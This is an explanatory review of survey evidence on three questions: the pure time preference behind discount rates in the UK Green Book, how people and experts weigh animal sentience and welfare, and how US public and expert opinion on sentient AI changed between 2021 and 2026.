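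Special ties are another possible reason for a positive δ. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps a society may favour its next generation over people in the year 3000. But such ties support a rate that falls to zero after a few generations. With δ fixed at 1%, someone living 1,000 years from now counts twice as much as someone living 1,070 years from now, although nobody alive today has closer ties to one than to the other.

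Extinction risk is the easiest reason to accept, but it isn't really time preference. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit 500 years from now has only about a 61% chance of reaching anyone. Multiplying by that probability has almost the same effect as a δ of 0.1%, which is how Stern justified his figure. One economist in Drupp and colleagues' survey suggested "0.2% or so" for catastrophic risk, or about an 18% chance of catastrophe per century. Respondents who reason this way may weight future and present welfare equally, so the surveys probably exaggerate how many experts have a true time preference.

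A fixed allowance for extinction in the discount rate can also mislead when the decision affects the risk of extinction. A project that halves the yearly risk makes every later benefit more likely to occur, so the rate used to judge the project would depend on whether it went ahead. In such cases, analysts need to model the risk explicitly.

### Official rates in 2026

The Green Book, the British government's manual for judging public spending, explicitly uses the Ramsey rule. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, issued with the February 2026 edition, sets the standard rate at 3.5%, falling to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

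Freeman and Groom (2026), who had both worked on the surveys of economists and philosophers, recommended changing the Green Book discount rate to 3%. The Treasury commissioned their independent report, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, and is free to reject it.

| Component | Current | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
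| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before the allowance for risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded to 2% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The current 1% allowance for risk covers catastrophe, including the end of society. If extinction accounted for all of it, humanity would have about a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Freeman and Groom think the allowance overstates the danger of total collapse. They would keep it at 1%, but on the grounds that most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. For projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, they would replace the 1% with −0.5%, giving a discount rate of 1.5%.

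Freeman and Groom also ran a new survey in January and February 2026. They advertised it through social media, learned societies and university departments, and anyone could answer, so its respondents represent a defined group less clearly than those in the 2014 survey. Most respondents wanted to base the rate on social welfare instead of market returns, and strongly supported rates that decline over time. Many expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, which would lower the discount rate for everyone with a positive η, whatever their view of future people.

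Freeman and Groom's review leaves the dispute over δ open. It lists both 0% and 0.5% as plausible and says that good evidence on society's preferences is scarce. They kept 0.5% partly because of expert opinion. For very long-term projects, officials currently repeat their calculations with δ at zero. Freeman and Groom would have them instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people can debate fairness between generations separately. Beyond 125 years, because small errors compound into huge ones, they would replace standard rates with a required full analysis of how each project affects welfare.

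## Measuring how much people and experts think animals count

Surveys about animals often merge three questions: whether an animal can feel anything, how much its suffering counts compared with a human's, and what people may do to it. Two people who agree that animals matter might answer these questions differently. One might think that a hen's pain counts for a tenth of a human's and still want to ban cages, while the other might count the pain in full but see nothing wrong with killing the hen painlessly for food.

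Most people and most specialists think that many animals can feel. They disagree much more about what follows from this, and people's stated views on farming poorly predict how they eat and vote.

### Which animals can feel

In a survey of 1,963 people in the UK, Rethink Priorities found that 83% thought lobsters can feel pain, 81% thought octopuses can, and 78% thought crabs can. Compassion in World Farming (2024), a campaign group, reports that 74% of people in another UK poll said fish can feel pain. The two polls probably aren't comparable, since it would be surprising if the public thought lobsters more likely than fish to feel pain.

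In the PhilPapers Survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) asked philosophers about consciousness instead of pain. In October and November 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers, made up of regular faculty members in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least 10 of 60 additional questions, and could choose to answer the rest. About 1,090 people answered an additional question about which groups have at least some conscious members.

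| Group | Accept or lean towards "some are conscious" | Reject it or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.1% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% |

Almost 5% of the philosophers did not say that adult humans are conscious, though only two denied it. When a few percent gave no answer about another group, that probably tells us nothing about whether they think that group is conscious. Philosophers were split on whether flies are conscious, and more than a quarter took neither side.

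Animal-behaviour researchers gave broadly similar answers. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 of them, almost half of whom were graduate students. 89% thought that most or all non-primate mammals have emotions, 78% said the same of birds and 53% of fish. The figures for consciousness were lower, at 73% for these mammals and 61% for birds, but the survey defined consciousness as an animal's awareness of its own existence, a stricter standard than having any experience at all. Respondents volunteered through university departments and Twitter, so people with a special interest in animal minds may be overrepresented.

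Zipple and colleagues also found that respondents attributed emotions less often to groups of animals they were less confident about. Across the eight groups, average confidence predicted how often respondents attributed emotions almost perfectly. Zipple and colleagues infer that when people are unsure whether an animal has feelings, they assume it doesn't. The pattern would also appear if the evidence for feelings were weaker in insects than in apes, but the respondents admitted to some bias. For example, 91% said an animal doesn't need facial expressions to have emotions, yet 51% said facial expressions had influenced their answers.

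*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which a group of biologists and philosophers launched in April 2024, allows for such doubt. It says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. A philosopher who thinks flies have a 20% chance of being conscious could sign the declaration and still answer "no" in the PhilPapers Survey.

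### Saving a human or an animal

People who agree that animals can feel may still disagree about how much they count. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked children aged 5 to 9 and adults whom to save when they could not save everyone. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs, but children often chose to save several dogs over one human.

Adults might favour the human because humans can think, plan and love in ways that dogs can't. Or they might be speciesist, meaning they give a being less weight because of its species. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations by describing humans and chimpanzees with the same mental abilities. In Study 1a, 250 Americans read about cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees at two levels of ability. At the lower level, neither could plan ahead or tell right from wrong.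 At the higher level, both had some language and could make basic plans. All could suffer equally. Participants chose who should get a life-saving medicine. In Study 1b, another 253 people considered chimpanzees that scientists had enhanced to human or superhuman intelligence.

| Choice | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the lower level (1a) | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
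| Both at the higher level (1a) | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Less able human, abler chimpanzee (1a) | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Chimpanzee abler, often at or above human level (1b) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Ability clearly affected participants' choices, but species mattered more. The results also weaken the explanation that people save humans because humans lose more by dying, not because of their species. More than three-quarters of participants still saved the human when the human and the chimpanzee had identical abilities and no plans for the future, even though both would seem to lose about the same.

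But their choices don't prove that they thought the chimpanzee's life was worth less. In later studies, which included intelligent extraterrestrials, many participants said that every species should put its own kind first. On this view, an alien would be right to save another alien over a human, much as parents may save their own child over a stranger's. Other participants thought that even non-humans should put humans first, which implies that humans have a higher status. Both groups would save the human in the chimpanzee dilemmas.

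Children seem to learn to put people before animals as they grow up. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told 152 children and 155 adults in the United States and Spain a story about magical snow that made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. Children were generally less likely than adults to save the person, even when the person and the monkey were equally clever, which suggests that children are less speciesist and not just less impressed by intelligence. The study doesn't show whether adults have learned a moral truth or a prejudice.

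Adults' answers also depend on how they approach the choice. Caviola (2020) found that people favoured humans over animals less, and dogs over other animals more, when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. When deliberating, they seemed to give dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs roughly equal status.

### Welfare ranges

The rescue dilemmas are about death, so we can learn little from them about how people would weigh an hour of a pig's pain against an hour of a person's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work many effective altruists use to compare charities, has tried to estimate part of that comparison for 11 farmed species. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* defines an animal's welfare range as the distance between the best and worst states it can experience, divided by the same distance for a human. The human range is therefore 1, and an animal's could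 in principle be higher.

For chickens, the calculation has four steps:

1. Assume hedonism, the theory that pleasure and pain are all that make a life go well or badly. Also assume that a chicken's greatest pleasure is as intense as its greatest pain.
2. Search the scientific literature for dozens of traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as behaviour that resembles anxiety.
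3. Convert the evidence into a range with several models. Some give a higher range to animals that share more of these traits with humans. Another supposes that simpler minds feel things more intensely, because they have less thought to dilute the experience.
4. Combine the models and adjust for the chance that chickens feel nothing. If the models gave 0.4 and the chance of sentience were 80%, for example, the adjusted range would be 0.32.

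Rethink Priorities' central estimate is that a chicken's range of experience is about 0.33 times as wide as a human's. If human experience runs from −100 to +100, a chicken's would run from about −33 to +33. A hen halfway to its worst possible pain would be at about −17 and a person halfway to theirs would be at −50, so the pain of three such hens would be about as bad as that of one such person over the same length of time.

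The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for chickens runs from about 0.002 to 0.87, so one person could be equivalent to about 500 hens or to just over one.

Many philosophers reject hedonism and think that friendship, knowledge or achievement can make a life better regardless of how it feels. Chickens presumably have less access to these goods. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are still a large part of welfare on other theories, so changing the theory would probably alter the estimated differences by less than a factor of ten. A change close to that limit could still raise an estimate of three hens to nearly 30.

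Another objection is that we know too little about animals' minds to put numbers on them. Researchers have never tested many species for many of the traits, and the gaps are largest for invertebrates and for traits related to emotion. No one has shown that animals with more of the traits feel more intensely, either. Rethink Priorities accepts that its figures are placeholders, but replies that people have to allocate money before better evidence exists, and that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the comparison. This reply seems right when the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. If the same money could relieve either one person or 1,000 hens of comparably severe pain, even a welfare range of 0.002 would favour the hens. If the choice were between one person and ten hens, the answer would depend on which part of the interval you believed.

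A welfare range also gives only the limits of an animal's experience. Judging how bad life in a cage is for a hen requires separate evidence. And if the worst pain a hen can feel is far more intense than its greatest pleasure, assuming the two are equally intense understates how bad its suffering can be.

Finally, some people think that equal amounts of welfare can have unequal moral weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that how much an interest counts depends partly on whose interest it is. Someone who agrees could accept the estimate of 0.33 and then reduce it again because the hen has a lower status. Many participants in the chimpanzee experiments may have reasoned similarly, since they favoured the human even though the chimpanzee could suffer just as much. Welfare ranges can't settle this disagreement, which is about how to value welfare, not how much of it an animal has.

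### What people may do to animals

Most people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save several others. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, the view that this rule doesn't apply to animals, so we may harm a few animals whenever doing so saves more. He called this view "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people".

Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, tested whether the public agrees. The 905 American participants read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals of one species unless scientists infected 10 healthy ones to find a vaccine. Each participant considered only one species and rated infecting the 10 from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). They could also say that harming the 10 would never be right, however many it saved.

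| Species | Average rating | "Never right" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

The average rating for pigs was less than a point above the midpoint. If people held Nozick's view, the ratings for animals would be close to 7 and almost nobody would choose "never right". Kahane and Caviola conclude in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* that people apply the same kind of moral rule to animals as to humans, but a much weaker one. This describes the average participant, but individuals varied widely, and a quarter of those who considered pigs treated the rule as absolute.

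People may be more willing to make such trade-offs in practice than in hypothetical cases. In an earlier experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, participants could press a button to redirect an electric shock from five mice to one. Of those who had the mice in front of them, 84% pressed it, while 66% of those who imagined the situation said they would.

Eating animals is a different issue, because the benefit goes to humans and is usually small. The PhilPapers Survey asked all its participants whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances. About 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that both are permissible, 26.5% thought that only animal products such as milk and eggs were, and 18.4% thought that neither was. So about 45% thought it wrong to eat meat, rising to 49% among specialists in normative ethics. Since 89% of those who answered the question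 about consciousness thought that cats are conscious, most philosophers who defend eating meat probably don't do so because they think mammals feel nothing.

The American public seems far more permissive, but it has answered a different question. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, 97% of US adults in a 2017 survey agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice. Someone could agree and still think eating meat is wrong, just as many people think that breaking a promise to a friend is a personal choice but still wrong.

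People object more to animal research when the benefit is smaller. In Ipsos' *Most Americans Support Vet-Supervised Animal Research* (2026), 25% of US adults said that biomedical research on animals is never acceptable, while 56% supported it for serious illnesses such as cancer. A group that promotes such research commissioned the poll, which may have influenced the choice of questions.

### Stated views, diets and votes

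The Sentience Institute's 2017 survey became well known for its results on farming. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports that 49% of US adults supported a ban on factory farming, 47% a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on all animal farming. Because 97% also called eating animals a personal choice, at least 44% must have held that view while supporting a ban on slaughterhouses, and many of them can't have thought through what a ban would do.

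Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* also found support for a ban on factory farming, among 56% of British and 45% of American respondents. People who knew more about common farming practices opposed them more strongly. In the 2021 wave of the Sentience Institute's survey, described in Ladak and Anthis's *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (2022), about 75% of respondents agreed with a statement expressing "some discomfort" with the industry, as worded in Our World in Data's *Livestock treatment and animal pain* (2026). People can agree with that statement without committing to eat differently.

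Diets show little sign of this concern. In the UK, 68% of people now identify as meat eaters, more than in 2022, according to the RSPCA's *Kindness Index 2026 key findings* (2026). The RSPCA's *Animal Kindness Index* (2026) reports that the share of adults who call themselves animal lovers has also risen, to 72%. At least 40% of people must therefore identify as both meat eaters and animal lovers.

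One explanation is that people adjust their beliefs about animals to fit what they eat. Psychologists call the conflict between loving animals and eating them the meat paradox. Studies reviewed in *Humans first* found that people tend to deny that animals can suffer when they think of those animals as food, and do so less for pets. If so, people's answers about what animals can feel result partly from how they treat those animals. The low "never right" figure for pigs might have a similar cause, since participants were more protective of squirrels, which are less intelligent but rarely eaten.

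However, some meat eaters may be consistent. A person can oppose factory farming but think that the meat they buy comes from animals that lived well. They can also support a ban that applies to everyone while doubting that one person giving up meat would help any animal, just as someone can favour a higher tax without sending extra money to the government. Attitudes also predict some behaviour. Caviola (2019) found that people's scores on a speciesism questionnaire predicted their food choices and donations to help animals.

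Referendums are a harder test of support than surveys because voters hear both campaigns and have to live with the result. In September 2022, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over up to 25 years, with about 37% in favour. The same year, voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, rejected a slaughterhouse ban by 52% to 48%. The 48% in favour is close to the 47% in the national survey, but Rethink Priorities points out that the ban's organisers mainly didn't want a slaughterhouse nearby and had no objection to one outside the city.

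Voters have been more willing to improve conditions than to abolish an industry. In 2018, about 63% of Californians voted for Proposition 12, which required more space for laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal, and banned the sale of products that did not meet the standard. In an experiment with hypothetical US candidates, Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* found that those who promised stronger regulations to reduce the number of animals on factory farms could expect 61% of the vote in a two-person race, and 55% among conservatives. The Californian result is stronger evidence, because those voters were agreeing to pay more for eggs and pork.

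## Tracking public opinion on sentient AI

AI systems, like hens and lobsters, raise the questions of whether they can feel and how people may treat them. But most people don't think a sentient AI exists yet, so their opinions about how to treat one are about a hypothetical case. Those opinions could change quickly as the technology does.

The Sentience Institute, which also ran the 2017 farming survey, has tracked these opinions since 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, so it would not have hoped for the fall in concern that it reports.

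### The same questions over five years

Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) gives the latest results of its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey. The researchers asked new samples of US adults 86 questions in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and November 2026. Each sample had 1,099 to 1,344 people, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis defined sentience for participants as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering (*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 2022). For most statements, participants chose one of six levels of agreement or "no opinion".

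Two of the 2026 figures in the table, on the moral circle and legal rights, come from *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media.

| Statement or question | Earlier result | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 75% (2021) | 64% |
| I support welfare standards that protect sentient AIs | 59% (2021) | 51% |
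| Sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48% (2021) | 37% |
| I support granting legal rights to sentient AIs | 38% (2023) | 31% |
| I support a global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 58% (2021) | 69% |
| Some AIs that exist now are sentient | 18% (2021) | 17% |

Agreement fell for all four statements about how to treat sentient AIs. Support for a ban on sentient AI rose to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and then 69%. That rise doesn't necessarily reflect a further loss of concern for AIs, since people might support a ban because they fear sentient machines or because they don't want anyone to create a machine that can suffer.

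Sentience Institute reports that Americans have also become more worried that AIs "may be harmful" to them personally, to people in the United States and to future generations. Gault reports one increase, from 69% to 82%. In 2026, 85% wanted AIs to be subservient to humans.

How many people agree depends heavily on the claim. In 2021, three-quarters thought sentient AIs deserved respect, but only about a quarter agreed that the welfare of AIs was one of the most important social issues in the world. The figures for the moral circle may be lower partly because the phrase was unfamiliar and the researchers didn't define it for participants.

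### What new samples can and cannot show

Because the wording stays the same, a new questionnaire can't explain a change between waves, but chance still could. Each wave has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between two waves has a margin of about 4. The fall in respect from 75% to 64% is far outside that margin, but the first part of the fall, to 71% in 2023, could have been due to chance.

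With 86 questions, about four would move by more than the margin of error even if nobody's opinion had changed. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) corrected for this and found that only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 were statistically significant. Two of the nine were increases in perceived threat and in moral concern for robot companions that resemble animals, so people can become more concerned about one kind of machine without wanting more protection for sentient AIs in general.

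Surveys that draw a new sample each time show only the net change in opinion. The share who think some current AI is sentient could have stayed near 17% because few people changed their minds, or because about as many people became convinced as gave up the idea. Researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly to find out.

The published percentages also leave out "no opinion" answers, which were about 17% of responses to statements about the treatment of AIs in 2021. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 620 agree with a statement, 210 disagree and 170 have no opinion. The published figure for agreement would be 75%. If 100 of the people with no opinion later come to disagree, it would fall to 67%, even though nobody who agreed has changed their mind. Many people who had no opinion have probably formed one after five years of news about AI, so this may explain some of the decline.

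People can also come to interpret the same wording differently over time. The survey's definition of "robots/AIs" covers robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs. A participant might have pictured a film character in 2021 but their bank's chatbot in 2026. Agreement could fall because people now imagine a less sympathetic machine, even if their feelings about each kind haven't changed.

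Finally, researchers have to recruit people the same way in every wave. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the survey both to their usual national sample and to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Although they used Prolific's "representative sample" option, the two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the national sample and 57% on Prolific. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps. If the researchers had changed recruiters between waves, they could have mistaken this nine-point difference for a change in public opinion. The same problem affects comparisons with other studies of sentient AI, many of which use Prolific.

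### How many people see a mind in a chatbot

The stable figure of 17% or 18% is surprising, given how much AI systems improved over those five years. The 18% who said yes in the first wave answered before ChatGPT existed. Some may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly, and others may believe that many objects have some kind of inner life. The same sorts of people may account for much of the 17% in 2026.

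Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) report a much higher figure in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 Americans recruited through Prolific to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). About 57% chose a number above 1, allowing at least some possibility that it was conscious.

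The findings that most Americans think ChatGPT may be conscious and that few think AI is sentient are compatible. The median rating was 6, so many of the 57% must have thought consciousness very unlikely. Someone who answered 6 would probably choose "no" or "not sure" in the Sentience Institute's 2024 survey, where 45% of the national sample said no and 38% were not sure. The questions also differ in substance, because one is about consciousness and the other is about sentience.

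Participants rated ChatGPT much higher for intelligence than for feeling, averaging about 59 out of 100 for abilities such as planning and reasoning but 12 for states such as happiness and fear. Scepticism about its consciousness also grew, if two slightly different studies are comparable. In an earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming, 33% gave the lowest possible rating for consciousness, compared with 43% thirteen months later. The later study also gave participants advice they believed came from ChatGPT. This probably didn't cause the greater scepticism, because those who did this task before rating consciousness gave somewhat higher ratings.

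What a chatbot writes affects whether people think it is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which passages that expressed emotion or reflected on the chatbot's own thinking increased the impression of consciousness more than apparent knowledge did. However, the same feature that strengthened this impression for some people weakened it for others. A company that trains its chatbot to talk about its feelings, or to avoid doing so, could therefore change public opinion without changing whether the system feels anything.

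*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI described as sentient, autonomous (able to govern itself), both or neither. Describing it as sentient did more to increase moral consideration for AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to increase the feeling that AI is a threat. People who read that an AI was sentient also tended to assume it was autonomous, more than the other way round. This complicates any question about "sentient AI", because many participants may imagine a machine that both feels and acts on its own goals.

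### Whether feeling is enough for legal protection

People who think an AI can feel may still want the law to give it little protection. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 Americans from Prolific how much the law should protect the welfare of nine groups, including AI systems that could feel pleasure and pain. The scale ran from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as possible). Participants also said whether each group included at least some "persons" for legal purposes, and whether its members should be able to sue in at least some cases. The table shows five of the groups.

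| Group | Desired protection | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| Animals | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI came last of all nine groups on both legal questions, and only corporations scored lower on desired protection. Martínez and Winter infer that people don't think the capacity to feel pleasure and pain is enough for legal rights. The result for animals supports this, since they can feel too but got 23 more points of protection. However, some participants may have found it hard to answer as though a machine could feel because they were sure that none ever could. In 2024, a quarter of the Sentience Institute's national sample said that sentient AI could never be possible.

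The answers about lawsuits are a poor measure of how much participants cared about each group. Participants wanted less protection for corporations than for sentient AI, yet nearly twice as many would let corporations sue as would let sentient AI sue. They probably considered whether a group could take part in a court case, which would also explain why they were much more willing to call people in the distant future persons than to let them sue.

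On average, participants thought the law gave sentient AI 24 points of protection out of 100 and wanted it to give 50, about twice as much. Someone could accurately report from this study either that Americans want much more protection for sentient AI or that two-thirds of them don't support treating it as a legal person.

The similarity between the 33% who accepted personhood and the 31% who supported legal rights in 2026 does not show that little has changed. Personhood and legal rights are different, and Martínez and Winter asked about "at least some" sentient AIs, which is easier to accept. They also counted undecided participants in the total, whereas the Sentience Institute leaves them out.

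### Hesitating to harm a chatbot

People can treat an AI more kindly than their opinions suggest. In *Moral Concern for AI*, Allen, Lewis and Caviola had 498 Americans play a three-round game with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, participants could earn a small bonus by harming the AI, which would then vividly simulate suffering. If they refused, the AI expressed gratitude.

Participants harmed the AI in 1.4 of the three rounds on average, and became less willing to do so in later rounds. Most doubted that AI can suffer, so many of them gave up money to spare something they thought probably had no feelings. Allen and colleagues suggest that people's moral impulses may extend even to AI systems they don't believe are conscious.

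That interpretation is plausible, but the result isn't overwhelming evidence of kindness. Participants took the money almost half the time, and refusing it cost them very little. Some may have refused because reading about suffering is unpleasant, much as someone might turn off a violent film without worrying about the actors. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming cruel to themselves or to the researchers. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, which suggests that the game engages some of the same dispositions as harming people does. It doesn't show whether participants thought they owed the AI anything.

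### Why concern may have fallen

Sentience Institute's researchers suspect that the main cause is people seeing AI as a threat. In their report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues suggested that people who pay more attention to the dangers of AI may have less sympathy for it. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the institute, told Gault that AI had become a personal and political issue, and mentioned job losses, data centres and low-quality AI content.

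Concern fell as perceived threat rose, but many other things also changed between 2021 and 2026. If fear reduces sympathy, the most fearful people should also be the least sympathetic. But in the first wave, in 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution about developing sentient AI, such as support for a ban, and moral consideration for it. Their experiments with Shank also count against a simple trade-off, because describing an AI as autonomous increased both perceived threat and moral consideration. Fear may have a different effect now that people associate AI with losing their own jobs, but nobody has shown this.

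Everyday use of chatbots could also have reduced concern, if it leads people to see them as ordinary tools. One participant in 2026 described AI tools as "non-living tools that don't have the capacity to experience feelings". In the 2024 comparison, 64% of the Prolific sample and 29% of the national sample had talked with an AI. People in the Prolific sample also showed less moral concern and were less likely to think that sentient AI already exists (11% vs. 17%).

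However, comparisons between individuals tend to point the other way. In 2021, people who had read or watched more about AI gave it more moral consideration, while owning an AI device made no difference. Pauketat and colleagues again found in 2024 that people with more exposure to AI were more concerned, so something else must have lowered concern on Prolific. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Americans more familiar with AI were more likely to attribute consciousness to chatbots. None of these comparisons can show the effect of familiarity, since people already fascinated by AI may use it and read about it more.

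Changing views of current AI systems can't easily explain the whole decline in respect. Participants' ratings of whether these systems have emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 they had returned to about the 2021 level, while respect was 11 points lower than in 2021. The fall in these ratings could still have contributed to the drop in respect after 2023.

A general political shift to the right is probably a weaker explanation than the other two. Martínez and Winter found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to accept that some sentient AIs would be persons, but their estimate implies that moving one step to the right on their seven-step political scale lowers acceptance by only about 2 percentage points. Even if the whole country had moved a full step, that would explain only a small part of the declines in the Sentience Institute's survey. Politics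 could have had a larger effect if one party's supporters had turned against AI in particular. Comparing each party's answers across the five waves would show whether this happened.

People may also have become less generous towards all non-humans, or less inclined to agree with kind-sounding statements. Researchers could check this with questions from the survey's first two waves, in which participants said whether animals and the environment deserve to be included in the moral circle, using the same wording as for sentient AI. If agreement fell equally for animals, the cause would have little to do with AI.

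Researchers could separate threat from familiarity by following the same people for several years and seeing which changes first. The University of Waterloo's announcement of Colombatto and Fleming's earlier survey listed changes within the same people over time as a subject for future research. If a person's fear of AI increased one year and their concern for it fell the next, that would fit the threat explanation, though a third factor could still cause both.

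Experiments would give stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to read about AI destroying jobs, and others to read about AI helping doctors or about an unrelated subject, then ask them all whether sentient AIs deserve respect. A second experiment could give people who rarely use chatbots free access and a reason to use one daily for a few months, while a similar group continued as before. If reading about job losses reduced concern for sentient AIs but using a chatbot did not, perceived threat would be the better explanation, and the opposite result would favor familiarity.

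## What AI researchers and specialists expect, compared with the public

Most people who answer surveys about sentient AI have no special knowledge of computers or minds, so researchers have put similar questions to experts. But no single profession knows the whole subject. AI researchers understand how the systems work, but many have never studied theories of consciousness. Neuroscientists and psychologists who study consciousness have based their theories mainly on humans and other animals. Philosophers know the arguments about whether a machine could feel, but haven't settled them. Very few people specialise in digital minds, and those who do may have chosen the subject because they already took the possibility seriously.

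AI researchers' forecasts turn out to be close to the public's, and people within each group disagree far more than the two groups do.

### Forecasts by AI researchers and the public

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Their definition of subjective experience covered perceiving things as well as feeling pleasure or pain, so a machine that had visual experiences but no feelings would count.

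Each respondent made forecasts in one of two formats. In the fixed-date format, respondents gave separate probabilities that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, that one would exist by 2034, and that one would exist by 2100. The standard deviations in the table are in percentage points.

| Date | Researchers: median | Mean | Standard deviation | Public: median | Mean | Standard deviation |
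|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 12% | 22 | 5% | 16% | 24 |
| 2034 | 25% | 34% | 32 | 30% | 36% | 32 |
| 2100 | 70% | 61% | 34 | 60% | 58% | 36 |

The median researcher was a little more doubtful than the public about current systems and a little more confident about 2100.

In the fixed-probability format, respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups gave a median of 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%. For 90%, the median was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public.

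This format doesn't let respondents answer "never". Someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance that AI will ever have subjective experience can name a year for 10%, but has to make up years for 50% and 90%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts too early. The public's answers suggest that it did. Members of the public who were asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave a median of only 60% for 2100, while those asked to name years expected 90% by 2075.

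In a separate question, respondents estimated the chance that AI will never have subjective experience. The median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public, and the means were 29% and 37%. This is one of the clearer differences between the groups. It also confirms the problem with the fixed-probability format, because at least half of the public put the chance of "never" at 25% or more, so they can't consistently name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have subjective experience.

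Dreksler and colleagues combined the two formats by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers. They found no significant difference between researchers and the public in the year by which AI with subjective experience became 50% likely.

The researchers came from a random sample of people who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, and everyone received the equivalent of $50, which reduces the risk that enthusiasts for machine consciousness were more likely to reply. A bigger limitation may be that many of these researchers don't work on the most advanced systems. The public sample came from Prolific, whose users have differed from a national sample in their attitudes to AI.

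### Disagreement within each group

The researchers disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. At least half put the probability that AI already had subjective experience in 2024 at 1% or less. The mean was 12%, so the other half must have averaged about 24%.

Respondents within each group disagreed even more about 2100. In both groups, the standard deviation was higher than the roughly 29 points expected if everyone had picked a number between 0 and 100 at random, so many people must have given answers near 0 or 100. The groups' means differed by less than 4 points, so knowing whether someone is an AI researcher is almost no help in predicting their forecast.

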